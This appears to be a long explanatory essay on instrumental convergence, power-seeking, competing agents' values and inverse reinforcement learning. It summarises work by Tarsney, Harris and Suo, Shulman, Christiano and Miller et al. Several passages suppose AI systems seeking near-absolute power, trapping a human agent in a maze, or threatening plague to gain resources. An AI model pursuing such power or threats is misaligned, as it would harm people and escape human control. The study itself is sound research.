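Tarsney also argues that inclusion and interiority cover several of the goals on Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery, the one that results from its doing nothing. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, then survival gives it at least as much power as death, and usually more. He calls this a slight idealisation, which assumes that nobody treats an idle agent differently from a dead one and that the agent doesn't value being alive or dead in itself. These assumptions fail if rivals would attack the agent just because it might act later, or if the agent wants to be dead.

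The case for information is stronger, because free information never removes a lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes) from the set an agent can choose from. An agent that learns which seam contains ore can still ignore this and dig where it would have dug anyway. This is closely related to Good's Theorem, that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney is more cautious about resources, because interiority applies only if money or energy would help with every goal.

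The results for inclusion and interiority also avoid some of the objections to counting reward functions. Their proofs don't assume that utilities can be rearranged among outcomes, so they apply even if we know that an agent probably likes clips more than nails. Permuted inclusion can rank Thorstad's Dreamland above the outside world because it treats outcomes as interchangeable, but ordinary inclusion can't, because an agent that enters Dreamland can never do anything outside it.

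### Two branches without a ranking

None of the four relations can compare every pair of subtrees, and Tarsney proves that no other ranking can either if it is at least weakly convergent. His proof uses two branches. With three outcomes, the veto branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. The boost branch lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each.

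An agent that dislikes only nails can use the veto to avoid them completely, for an expected utility of 1. With the boost, the chance of nails is at least 1/5, so the agent's expected utility is at most 4/5. An agent that likes only clips gets them with probability 1/2 using the veto and 3/5 using the boost.

| Utility of clips, staples and nails | Veto | Boost | Better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
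| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 | Veto |
| 1, 1/3, 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Neither |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 | Boost |

If an agent's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0, its choice depends on whether the middle one is worth more or less than 1/3. Suppose 99% of agents dislike exactly one product and like the other two equally, with each product equally likely to be the disliked one. The remaining 1% have values spread over all the other possibilities. This distribution meets Tarsney's three conditions, and at least 99% of agents choose the veto. If 99% of agents instead like exactly one product, at least 99% choose the boost. So whichever branch a ranking puts higher, most agents choose the other under some distribution that meets the conditions.

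In the triangle, the veto's lotteries form an upside-down triangle whose corners are the midpoints of the outer edges. The boost's lotteries form a smaller upright triangle whose corners stick out through the sides of the veto's triangle. Neither triangle contains the other, and relabelling the products doesn't move either one, so the permuted relations don't help rank the two.

Tarsney considers measuring power by averaging, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent can give to that set. The agent can give any single product a probability of 1/2 with the veto and 3/5 with the boost, and any pair of products a probability of 1 with the veto and 4/5 with the boost. Including the empty set and the set of all three products, the average is about 0.69 for the veto and 0.65 for the boost. The veto gives the agent more power by this measure, but an agent that likes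 only one product still does better with the boost. Turner and colleagues' POWER also assigns a number to every subtree, but it requires choosing a distribution of values first.

Economists have found a similar limit. *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice* considers an agent that ranks sets of options before it knows which options will still be available when it chooses. Any complete ranking that respects inclusion could belong to such an agent. So if we know only that an agent wants to keep good options open, we can't tell which of two sets it would choose when neither includes the other.

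Tarsney attributes the disagreement to what different agents want power for. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants to make the few good ones more likely. Giving one agent the other's values may change which branch it takes at the first step, although it would consider either choice, when making it, the one that gives it more power.

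### Absolute power

Some forms of power are attractive to both kinds of agent. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so an agent who has it can reach every point in the triangle. No other situation offers any agent higher expected utility. Absolute power is probably unattainable, but nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change.

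Suppose an agent could give any product it chose a probability of 98%, leaving 1% for each of the others. Almost every agent, including one that liked only clips, would prefer this to either the veto or the boost, so the disagreement that made the two branches impossible to rank nearly disappears. The exceptions are agents that place their second choice more than about 98% of the way from their worst to their best, which would still choose the veto.

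But an agent may have to gamble to get such power. Suppose that doing nothing leads to one of three products, each equally likely, while a bid for absolute power gives the agent its favorite product if it succeeds and its least favorite if it fails. An agent that likes only clips makes the bid if the chance of success is above 1/3. An agent that dislikes only nails needs a chance above 2/3, because doing nothing already gives it a 2/3 chance of avoiding nails. If the chance of success is 1/2, the first agent makes the bid and the second does nothing.

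Tarsney concludes that convergence is most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, unless seeking it has serious downsides or they already expect to do well without it. It is much less useful for predicting agents in a world like ours today, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is risky and may rule out other things an agent wants, like a quiet private life. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly argues that classic accounts of the danger from AI rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. If takeover is harder than that, an AI faces more complicated trade-offs.

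### Probabilities, aversion and other people's power

Apart from the result for interiority, Tarsney's theorems don't show how much more likely an agent is to choose more power. Calculating that requires a specific distribution of values. For example, if the three products have independent utilities, uniform between 0 and 1, two-thirds of agents choose the veto over the boost. Tarsney leaves such calculations to later work. He thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is worrying enough. He thinks it would be more useful to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and failure would have serious consequences.

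He also leaves out agents that care about their own actions, such as one averse to seeking power. If an aversion can be arbitrarily strong, no goal is absolutely convergent. He suggests that weak and strict convergence might still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it.

Three of Gallow's four relations fail if outcomes record which branch the agent took, as they do in his grand worlds. Inclusion fails because no lottery on one branch is available on the other. Interiority and permuted interiority fail because every lottery on a branch gives zero probability to every outcome of the other branch, and so lies on the boundary of the space of lotteries. Only permuted inclusion can still rank the two branches, and it guarantees only weak convergence. Agents may still be more likely to take one branch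 in a particular case, as they are in Pac-Man, but showing this requires an argument about that case.

Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random. They might predictably have values that make them uninterested in power or make their power harmless. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Once they want different toppings and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting their choice only if the others can't prevent it.

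## How long agents with different values act alike, alone and among rivals

Two agents with different values can diverge after the first step or make the same changes for years. How long they act alike depends a lot on how many purposes each change can serve. A mine, a road or a dam helps an agent make clips, staples or almost anything else out of steel, whereas a heap of finished staples is useful only to someone who wants staples. Many changes fall in between. Plain wire can become clips or staples, but an agent that draws its wire to the finer gauge that suits staples has already given up some of the other uses.

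### A stock that doubles

A small illustrative model shows how long agents with different values can act alike. Each agent starts with one unit of general-purpose machinery, which doubles every period if left alone. The agent can turn any of its machinery into finished goods at any time, one item per unit, but finished goods don't multiply and the agent can't turn them back. Its utility is the number of clips, or of staples, that it has at a deadline after ten periods.

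The agent gets one clip if it converts its unit at the start and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if it waits until the deadline. Converting a unit even one period early yields one clip instead of two. So neither the paperclip agent nor the staple agent converts anything until the deadline. D_t, the distance between the forecasts for the two valleys, stays at zero for ten periods and then jumps to 1.

This result assumes that general-purpose machinery grows as fast as any other kind. Suppose an agent could start with machines that make only its own product, and that these grew by a factor of 2.1 each period, 5% more than the factor of 2 for general-purpose machinery. After ten periods it would have about 1,668 items instead of 1,024, so both agents would specialise on the first day and there would be no common phase. A distant observer might still describe both as building up machinery.

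### Patience and deadlines

The agents in this model don't mind waiting. Suppose instead that each item counts once, when the agent makes it, and loses value for every period of delay. Waiting one more period is then better if the growth factor multiplied by the discount factor is more than 1. If machinery doubles each period, this is true for any discount factor above 0.5.

Patience matters more when growth is slower. At 5% growth, an agent with a discount factor of 0.97 gains by waiting, because 1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185. With a factor of 0.94 the product is 0.987, so the agent converts everything immediately. A unit left for ten periods until the deadline is worth about 1.20 items today to the more patient agent and 0.88 to the less patient one. Two patient agents with different goals would therefore keep their valleys identical for ten periods, while two impatient agents with the same pair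 of goals would make theirs different on the first day.

Growth usually slows as an agent uses up the best ore. Suppose the growth rate starts at 100% and halves every period. An agent with a discount factor of 0.97 needs growth of at least 3.1% to justify waiting, so it stops after six periods. An agent with a factor of 0.94 needs about 6.4%, so it stops after four.

A patient agent with no deadline has no best plan if its machinery will keep doubling forever. Whenever it considers converting everything to clips, it could make twice as many by waiting one more period, but if it always waits, it never makes any, which is the worst outcome. Two such agents with different values could fill their valleys with identical machinery and never reveal what it was for. In a real valley the ore would run out, which gives even an endlessly patient agent a reason to stop waiting.

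### Values that end the common phase early

An agent that cares only about the final total, and whose machinery is safe, prefers 1,024 clips to any smaller number, even if each extra clip matters less to it than the one before. Diminishing returns therefore give it no reason to convert sooner. They make a difference when the agent wants goods at several different times, or when it might lose its stock.

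An agent might want a supply of clips on each of eleven dates, from the start to the deadline, and value doubling the supply on one date as much as doubling it on any other. Its best plan is then to set aside an eleventh of its starting stock for each date, so it converts about 9% immediately and makes about 93 clips at the deadline. If the staple agent has the same preferences about timing, the two valleys differ from the first day, although 91% of the machinery is still the same.

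Risk has a similar effect. Suppose that each period there is a 10% chance of a flood, which would destroy all the machinery but no finished goods. An agent that values every clip equally still waits, because 0.9 × 2 is more than 1, and it ends up with nothing about 65% of the time. An agent that cares most about its first few clips would put some aside early.

A fixed target or a concern for the land can also end the period in which agents act alike. In the next table, the valley has 1,024 plots, and each unit of machinery or finished item covers one plot. The first agent wants as many clips as possible by the deadline. Neither agent delays work it intends to do anyway.

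| What the second agent wants | Periods before it departs from the first |
|---|---|
| As many staples as possible | 10 |
| As many staples as possible, with half the valley untouched | 9 |
| Exactly 100 staples | 7 |
| As many staples as possible, with 90% of the valley untouched | 6 |
| As many staples as possible, with 99% of the valley untouched | 3 |
| No more land touched at all | 0 |

The agent that wants 100 staples has 64 units after six periods and 128 after seven, so it doesn't need to grow further. The agent that wants 99% of the valley untouched can cover ten plots, and it covers eight after three periods. Because growth is exponential, agents that care a great deal about the land can behave for a while like one that doesn't care at all. If the machinery instead spread at a steady rate that filled the valley in ten periods, the agent that wanted to save half would stop after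 five, and the one that wanted to save 99% would stop almost immediately.

### Two agents in one maze

So far each agent has had a valley to itself. In a shared valley, an agent that converts machinery into goods early also ends up with less land than a rival that keeps growing. For example, suppose two agents start with one plot each, and the first doubles its machinery every period. The second also doubles its machinery, but then converts a tenth of it into goods and ships them elsewhere, so it grows by a factor of only 1.8 per period. After nine periods the first agent holds 512 plots and the second about 198, and the valley fills up during the tenth. If the second agent had postponed the conversion, it would have held half the valley.

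In October 2022, Harris and Suo tested whether agents with unrelated goals get in each other's way. Their paper, *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, extended Turner and colleagues' POWER to two agents in a maze of 31 cells. Agent H stands for a human and agent A for a powerful AI. Each pair of positions is a separate state, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 states. Each agent has a random reward between 0 and 1 for every state, unrelated to the other agent's.

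H learns first, finding the best policy for each of many reward functions while A moves at random. H's policies then stay fixed while A learns the best response to each, because Harris and Suo assume that a powerful AI would learn much faster than a person. They calculated each agent's POWER in every state by averaging over pairs of reward functions, one for each agent, and then correlated the two agents' POWER across all states. A positive correlation means that the agents tend to do well from the same states, and a negative one means that states good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

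| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the agents' goals are independent. In one comparison, with short-sighted agents that could share a cell, H had a POWER of 0.680 when A stood in a corridor and 0.653 when A stood at a junction, where A had more ways to move. Harris and Suo conclude that agents with independent goals tend to compete over the means of achieving them.

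Once the agents could no longer share a cell, short-sighted agents both did badly when next to each other. This gave them a common interest in staying apart, which weakened the negative correlation. With far-sighted agents the correlation became more negative, because A could trap H in a dead-end corridor. A's POWER was highest where it had a chance to do this. This advantage appeared abruptly when Harris and Suo raised the discount factor above about 0.9.

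The design explains part of the result. Since rewards belong to pairs of positions, H faces a new set of rewards whenever A moves, as Harris and Suo acknowledge. An agent that values paperclips wouldn't normally care where another agent was standing. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, and the agents could share cells, H's POWER would depend only on H's cell and A's only on A's, so the correlation over all 961 states would be exactly zero. The design also gives H no chance to adapt to A. The change from −0.32 to −0.45 is better evidence of competition, because in that comparison Harris and Suo changed only whether the agents could block each other. They describe their findings as existence proofs based on a few examples, and say they are far from knowing how general the effect is.

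### Expanding first and spending later

An agent that would lose territory by spending resources early can delay the spending. Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, argues that this would make civilisations with very different values almost equally competitive. He imagines two civilisations that begin colonising space from nearby places at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can. If the Eudaimonians stopped to build a happy society at every star, the Locusts would overtake them. But the Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start spending on happiness.

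The Eudaimonians' probes must carry instructions about what to do at the end. Shulman guesses that these might add a billionth to a probe's stored data, which is itself a small part of its mass, and so might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year. Chance differences in the spacing of stars or in meteorite impacts would matter far more. These figures are rough guesses, but even if the instructions slowed the probes a thousand times as much, the Eudaimonians would be only ten light-years behind.

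The argument requires a limit on how far anyone can go. If unclaimed resources extended forever in every direction, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones, however small the difference in speed. Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light-years are reachable, and this limit acts like the deadline in the growth model. The limit also affects how much each side wastes. At first both would burn resources to speed up their front line, for instance by dismantling whole solar systems to build rockets. As the unclaimed galaxies ran out, extra speed would gain less and less, so the Eudaimonians would burn fewer resources this way.

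In the comments, one reader objected that the plan needs a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another reader suggested that copying errors could produce probes that never switched to making people happy, and that defending the captured stars might use up all the resources they yielded. Shulman argues in the post that computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors, which makes lasting mutations far rarer than in living things. He replied to the concern about defence that interstellar distances are large, and that the threat of attack might rule out plans lasting trillions of years but would still allow the Eudaimonians to use their resources quickly. That answer is less convincing if the neighbouring Locusts remain armed, because it might never be safe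 for the Eudaimonians to stop competing.

The same reader asked whether the probes might themselves be conscious and suffer. Shulman thought this would hardly change the total, because the probes would use far fewer resources than the societies that followed. But an agent that refused to cause any suffering along the way couldn't start by copying the Locusts and change course later.

### Copying a rival's strategy

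Christiano (2019) makes a related argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* about a world that people share with AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of humans of similar size could use a matching strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later how to use it, as with money.

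Christiano credits Jessica Taylor with the argument that uses this assumption. Suppose such AIs control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans form 99 groups, each as good as the AIs at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AIs, and humans would keep 99% of the total. Replacing an agent's values would then change what it eventually did with its share, but not the size of that share.

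A strategy of gathering resources is the easiest to copy, because a group with different values can gather money in the same way and spend it on its own goals. Copying is harder when the strategy depends on other people's values. If a group gains influence by working mainly with people who agree with it, only a group whose values are at least as common can do the same. A majority can therefore copy a minority, but the reverse may not be possible.

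Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He considers AI alignment the most important. If every very capable AI inevitably wanted paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for people who wanted paperclips and useless to everyone else. Threats are another. Agents that make up 1% of the world could threaten to destroy it unless they received half, and the other 99% would have no way to copy this. An AI that cared only about paperclips could also threaten to release a plague, whereas humans who want to stay alive need to protect their bodies and ecosystems. Humans could also have an advantage, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure.

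Humans also want things besides influence over the distant future. Christiano says that if humans spent only a tenth of their resources on that influence while the AIs spent all of theirs, it wouldn't be surprising if the AIs ended up with 10% of it instead of 1%. As in the shared valley, the agent that spends some of its stock early ends up with a smaller share. People may also have scruples about how they acquire resources, and an agent without such scruples could gain an advantage. But a majority doesn't have to rely on copying, since it could also tax those who save everything for later or stop a minority from doing something harmful.

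Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to the truth to act on. Twenty-three readers estimated the probability that he was right about this, with answers ranging from 5% to 75% and a median of 28%. They were volunteers on a forum, so their answers show only that the claim was controversial there.

Wei Dai, a commenter, objected that people can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. An AI that defers to its user's short-term wishes would also defer to the user's mistakes, and so do worse than an AI that pursues its own goal directly. Christiano replied that the wish could be as broad as acquiring flexible influence for the user, leaving the AI to work out how. This solves the subtlety problem if the AI can judge what the user would approve of on reflection. It doesn't help users who ask for the wrong thing, and Christiano acknowledged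 that he worries about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future.

### Wanting what others want

An agent's rivals also affect which resources are worth having. *Agents synchronization*, a post about how agents become more alike by interacting, describes Pam, who makes paperclips, and Pym, who builds huge pyramids on the Moon. Pam cares about metal on Earth and Pym cares about lunar rock, but both need uranium for energy. Pym has a reason to control some metal too, because he can trade it to Pam for uranium or threaten to destroy her paperclips if she takes his uranium. Without Pam, he might have left the metal in the ground.

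Trade can therefore make two agents gather the same resources even when those resources are directly useful to only one of them. But this works best between agents of similar strength. If Pam were much more powerful than Pym, his owning metal would give her a reason to attack him. According to the post, having gold was a curse for many nations.

### When rivals change an agent's values

In all these cases the agents keep their original goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that dealing with others could also lead an agent to replace its goals. The paper assumes, as Omohundro and Bostrom do, that the agent judges any such change by its present goals. A change will usually serve those goals only if the agent cares how others treat it and those others can see at least part of its utility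 function.

An agent may do better by changing its goals than by keeping them and acting as if they had changed, because others may respond to the change itself. Miller and colleagues give the example of two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly rewrites its utility function so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. An agent that only pretended to have made this change would get the same deal if nobody could tell the difference, but rivals have good reason to check. If both agents make the change, neither gets anything.

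Agents can also merge their goals to form an alliance. In another of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser agree to each give half their weight to clips and half to tacks, because both expect to do better by cooperating. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its values. Suppose fighting would leave the pair with 150 clips and 150 tacks, while joining the third agent would produce no clips and 400 tacks. Under the merged goals, fighting is worth 150 and joining is worth 200, so they join. The paperclip maximiser has agreed to every change and ends up trying to rid the universe of paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that, at the first merger, it should have added a rule against any later change that would be worse by its original goals.

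The pressure is strongest in a "hyper-competitive" environment, where many agents with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive, falling slightly behind is fatal, and the agents don't coordinate to reduce the competition. Suppose an agent gains more resources by devoting a larger share of its utility function to influencing others, for example by making itself a trustworthy ally. Any agent that holds back will then die out, and the share will approach 1 among the survivors. Agents that began with entirely different goals could end up with nearly the same ones. Swapping their original values would then make little difference to their surroundings, even in the long run.

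Miller and colleagues stress that such convergence is only a possibility. The agents might agree to limit p, although each would be tempted to cheat. Competition can also preserve a mixture of values. Suppose two passive agents get 2 each when they meet, two aggressive agents get nothing, and in a mixed meeting the aggressive agent gets 3 and the passive one gets 1. Whichever type is in the minority then gets more on average, so neither drives out the other. The two types do equally well when half the agents are aggressive.

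An agent that can ignore everyone else has no reason to change its goals in this way. Tarsney expects convergence on power to be most useful for predicting agents close to absolute power, whereas Miller and colleagues expect values to converge where no agent is strong enough to ignore its rivals. Miller and colleagues object to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which says that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept a weaker form, which says that each combination is possible in some environment. For example, an agent alone in a valley can go on wanting paperclips however intelligent it becomes.

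## Whether values can be inferred from a changed environment

A visitor who finds a mine, a furnace and a coil of wire in a valley may wonder what the agent there wants. If agents with different values always changed the valley in different ways, a visitor who understood it well enough could infer the agent's values from these changes. If even that visitor can't, at least two sets of values must lead to the same changes.

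Suppose an agent is in a room with only one door, and clips, staples and nails all lie beyond it. An observer thinks the agent is equally likely to want any of the three. When the agent opens the door, the observer should still think so, because an agent with any of these goals would have opened it.

We can measure this evidence in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. If a fraction q of the candidates would take an action, seeing the agent take it provides log₂(1/q) bits, so an action that more candidates would take provides less evidence. Every candidate would open the door, so q is 1 and the observer learns nothing. In the Pac-Man example with ninety-nine fruits, 99% of the assignments favour going right, so seeing Pac-Man go right provides only about 0.014 bits. Seeing which of the hundred outcomes he chooses provides about 6.6 bits.

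Even a final choice doesn't fully reveal an agent's preferences. In the version with two fruits, two of the six assignments remain possible after Pac-Man takes the apple, because the observer can't tell whether he would rather have the cherry or die.

### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behavior, the reverse of finding a good policy for a given reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the function it was minimizing.

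Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal in a Markov decision process. If rewards belong to states, the condition is an inequality, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives in a set of lecture slides. For every state s and every alternative action a, the policy's own action a₁ must satisfy

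Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V(s′) is the discounted total reward the agent expects from state s′ if it keeps following the policy. In other words, no other action may lead to better states on average.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, because both sides are then zero. So an agent that cared about nothing could have dug the mine. Other rewards can satisfy it too. Suppose an agent can walk from the yard to either the mine or the forest, and must then stay there forever. If it goes to the mine, we learn only that the mine's reward is at least as high as the forest's. The agent could make the same choice whether the rewards were 10 and 9 or 10 and −1,000.

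As a heuristic for choosing among the candidates, Ng and Russell suggest a reward function that makes the observed policy better than its rivals by as wide a margin as possible. In the example, this would select the largest difference in reward between the mine and the forest that the observer allows, even if the agent only slightly preferred the mine.

Someone who wanted only to imitate the agent in the same valley could use any reward that produced the right policy. But Cao and colleagues point out that predicting what the agent will do in a changed environment requires knowing the reward it actually has. If the mine collapsed, an agent that loved digging would start another hole, while one that wanted clips might look for scrap.

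### Rewards that differ by a potential

Some changes to a reward function never affect what an agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move:

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. They prove that R′ has the same optimal policies as R, whatever potentials we choose. Adding rewards this way is a form of reward shaping, which people use to help agents learn faster.

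For a numerical check, suppose an agent in the yard can either press scrap into 4 clips, which ends its work, or walk to the mine and make 10 clips on the next move. The discount factor is 0.9. The potentials are 2 for the yard, 20 for the mine and 0 for the finished state.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yard to finish, using scrap | 4 | 4 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 2 |
| Yard to mine | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 |
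| Mine to finish | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −10 |

With the original rewards, the scrap is worth 4 and the mine is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. With the shaped rewards, the scrap is worth 2 and the mine is worth 16 − 0.9 × 10 = 7. Both totals fall by 2, the potential of the yard. The potentials of later states cancel because the agent gains each one on entering the state and loses it, at the same discount, on leaving.

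The agent with shaped rewards behaves exactly like one that only wants clips, and its valley would match the other agent's in every period, even though its rewards for individual moves look like those of an agent that loves mines and hates making clips. The two agents probably don't have different values in any interesting sense, because their total rewards for complete histories differ only by a constant, and adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change any choices. So this ambiguity is mostly about how we divide a total among the steps that lead to it.

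A bonus that isn't based on a potential can change behavior. Suppose we added 5 to the original reward each time the agent entered the mine, and the agent could walk back to the yard. Walking in and out forever would be worth 5/(1 − 0.9²), or about 26, compared with 14 for entering once and making the clips. With the shaped rewards, walking back carries a penalty of 18.2, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the loop.

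Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse, that shaping by a potential is the only change to the reward, apart from rescaling, that is sure to preserve the optimal policy if we assume nothing more about the environment. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Porteus with an earlier version of the main result, from 1975, and notes that the converse relies on an assumption about the environment's transitions. But in a particular valley, many other rewards can fit the same policy, as the choice between the mine and the forest showed.

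### Changing the agent's patience or surroundings

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its values than a perfect one, because the frequency of its mistakes shows how strongly it prefers one action to another. Cao and colleagues consider a Boltzmann agent, which picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/λ), where Q is the action's value, including everything expected to follow from it, and λ sets how random the choices are. If λ is 1 and the agent digs 88% of the time and uses scrap the other 12%, then Q is about 2 higher for digging than for using scrap.

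The observer still doesn't know whether the agent enjoys digging or wants what comes afterwards. With n states and k actions, a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state has n × k numbers. The policy fixes only n × (k − 1) of these, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state's value. Cao and colleagues prove that every choice of these n values gives exactly one reward function consistent with the policy.

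They also prove that observing behavior under the same rewards but two different discount factors would determine those rewards, except for a constant added to all of them. Suppose using scrap is worth nothing, while digging brings a reward d immediately and L the next day. At a discount factor of 0.9, the total d + 0.9L is 2 both for an agent that enjoys digging (d = 2, L = 0) and for one that dislikes digging but wants the ore (d = −2.5, L = 5). At a discount factor of 0.5, the first agent's total is still 2 but the second's is 0, so the first digs 88% of the time and the second only half the time.

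A visitor usually can't make an agent less patient, but may be able to change its surroundings. Cao and colleagues show that one can also infer an agent's values by observing it in sufficiently different environments. If a flood ruined the presses and made the ore useless, the agent that enjoyed digging would still dig 88% of the time, and the other only about 8%. Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning don't compare environments and tacitly assume that the agent is short-sighted, so they would attribute the whole difference of 2 to the pleasure of digging.

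*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) also addresses the ambiguity, for perfectly rational agents, by letting the observer choose several environments and watch the same agent in each. Suppose an agent values nails at 0 and clips at 1, and we want to know its value for staples, which lies somewhere in between. We offer it either a staple or a gamble that gives a clip with probability ½ and a nail otherwise. If it takes the staple, staples are worth at least ½, and we next set the probability of a clip to ¾. Each choice halves the remaining range, so seven choices locate the value to within 0.01. The visitor to a valley can't set up such choices and sees only those the agent happened to face there.

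More data of the same kind can't replace this variety. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) find in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data, whether the data show an expert at work or someone's choices between possible courses of events. How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward is used for. An observer who confuses a reward with its shaped version will still find the best policy for the valley, but may mispredict what the same agent would do at another discount factor. For example, with the rewards in the shaping table and a discount factor of 0.3, an agent that wants clips uses the scrap, which is worth 4 to it, compared with 3 for the mine. An agent with the shaped rewards goes to the mine, which is worth 16 − 3 = 13 to it, compared with 2 for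 the scrap.

All these methods also need a model of how the agent's behavior depends on its rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no simple model can fully capture this relationship for people. An observer with a wrong model can be confident in a false conclusion. Suppose the visitor sees the impatient agent use the scrap but assumes a discount factor of 0.9. The clips from the mine would then be worth 9 and those from the scrap 4, so the visitor would conclude that the agent assigns digging a penalty of at least 5, when in fact it only dislikes waiting.

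### Inferring preferences from a single state

An observer who arrives after the agent has acted sees only the result. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) shows that a single state of the environment can still be evidence of what someone wanted, because people have already shaped their surroundings to suit themselves.

In the main example in "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World", Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The robot sees that the vase is intact although Alice has been moving around the room for some time. If she didn't care about vases, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that she does care and goes around it.

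The algorithm assumes that Alice began acting T steps ago and represents her reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases. For a given set of weights, it calculates how likely she was to take each possible path, assuming she usually, but not always, chose well. It then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in the observed state and adjusts the weights to make that state more likely.

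Suppose Alice would knock over a vase on three of the four shortest routes across a room. If she doesn't care about the vase and picks one of the four at random each time, it survives one crossing with probability ¼ and five crossings with probability 1/1,024. If she does care, it almost certainly survives. An intact vase therefore favours the hypothesis that she cares by about 4 to 1 after one crossing and 1,000 to 1 after five. A carpet looks the same whether or not anyone has walked on it, so it provides no such evidence.

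Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grids. When the robot found two apples in a basket that had started empty, it inferred that Alice wanted apples and began to pick them. It never picked any under two comparison methods, which penalised it for changing things or for making states harder to reach. In another grid, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was missing. The algorithm inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries. The evidence hardly distinguished between the two, since either preference would have led her to use a battery to run the train.

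The method failed when Alice had no chance to show her preference. If a vase stood far from any sensible path between her starting point and her goal, the fact that it was intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered paths on which she could have broken the vase.

The assumed length of Alice's activity, T, also matters. If the algorithm assumed that she had taken only one or two steps, it remained unsure what she wanted, because those steps could have served many goals. The valleys have the same problem during the common phase, however long it lasts, since every step then serves both goals. If the algorithm assumed that Alice had been active for much longer than she had, it became more confident that she wanted to avoid breaking vases. But it became less likely to infer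 that she wanted apples, since picking only two in a hundred steps would mean she didn't want them very much.

These experiments relied on knowing how the environment works and on features that the researchers chose by hand. A visitor who doesn't know how the valley works can't tell whether an agent caused a given feature of it. Choosing the wrong features is also a problem, since a visitor might record the amount of wire but not its thickness, and miss the one early sign of staples. The algorithm also had to consider every possible past, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, a follow-up paper, tries to extend the approach to more complex tasks by learning the features rather than having researchers choose them.

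Shah and colleagues say their method would miss people's preference for oxygen in the atmosphere, because people didn't put it there. Similarly, if an agent values the trout in the stream and nothing has ever threatened the trout, the valley may contain no trace of that value.

### Mistaking a means for an end

A visitor who finds furnaces in many valleys might conclude that agents value furnaces for their own sake, when agents may only use them to get something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) examine what happens when someone makes this kind of mistake and then builds an agent with the inferred values. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but if she is only trying to stay healthy, she might prefer a healthier ice cream.

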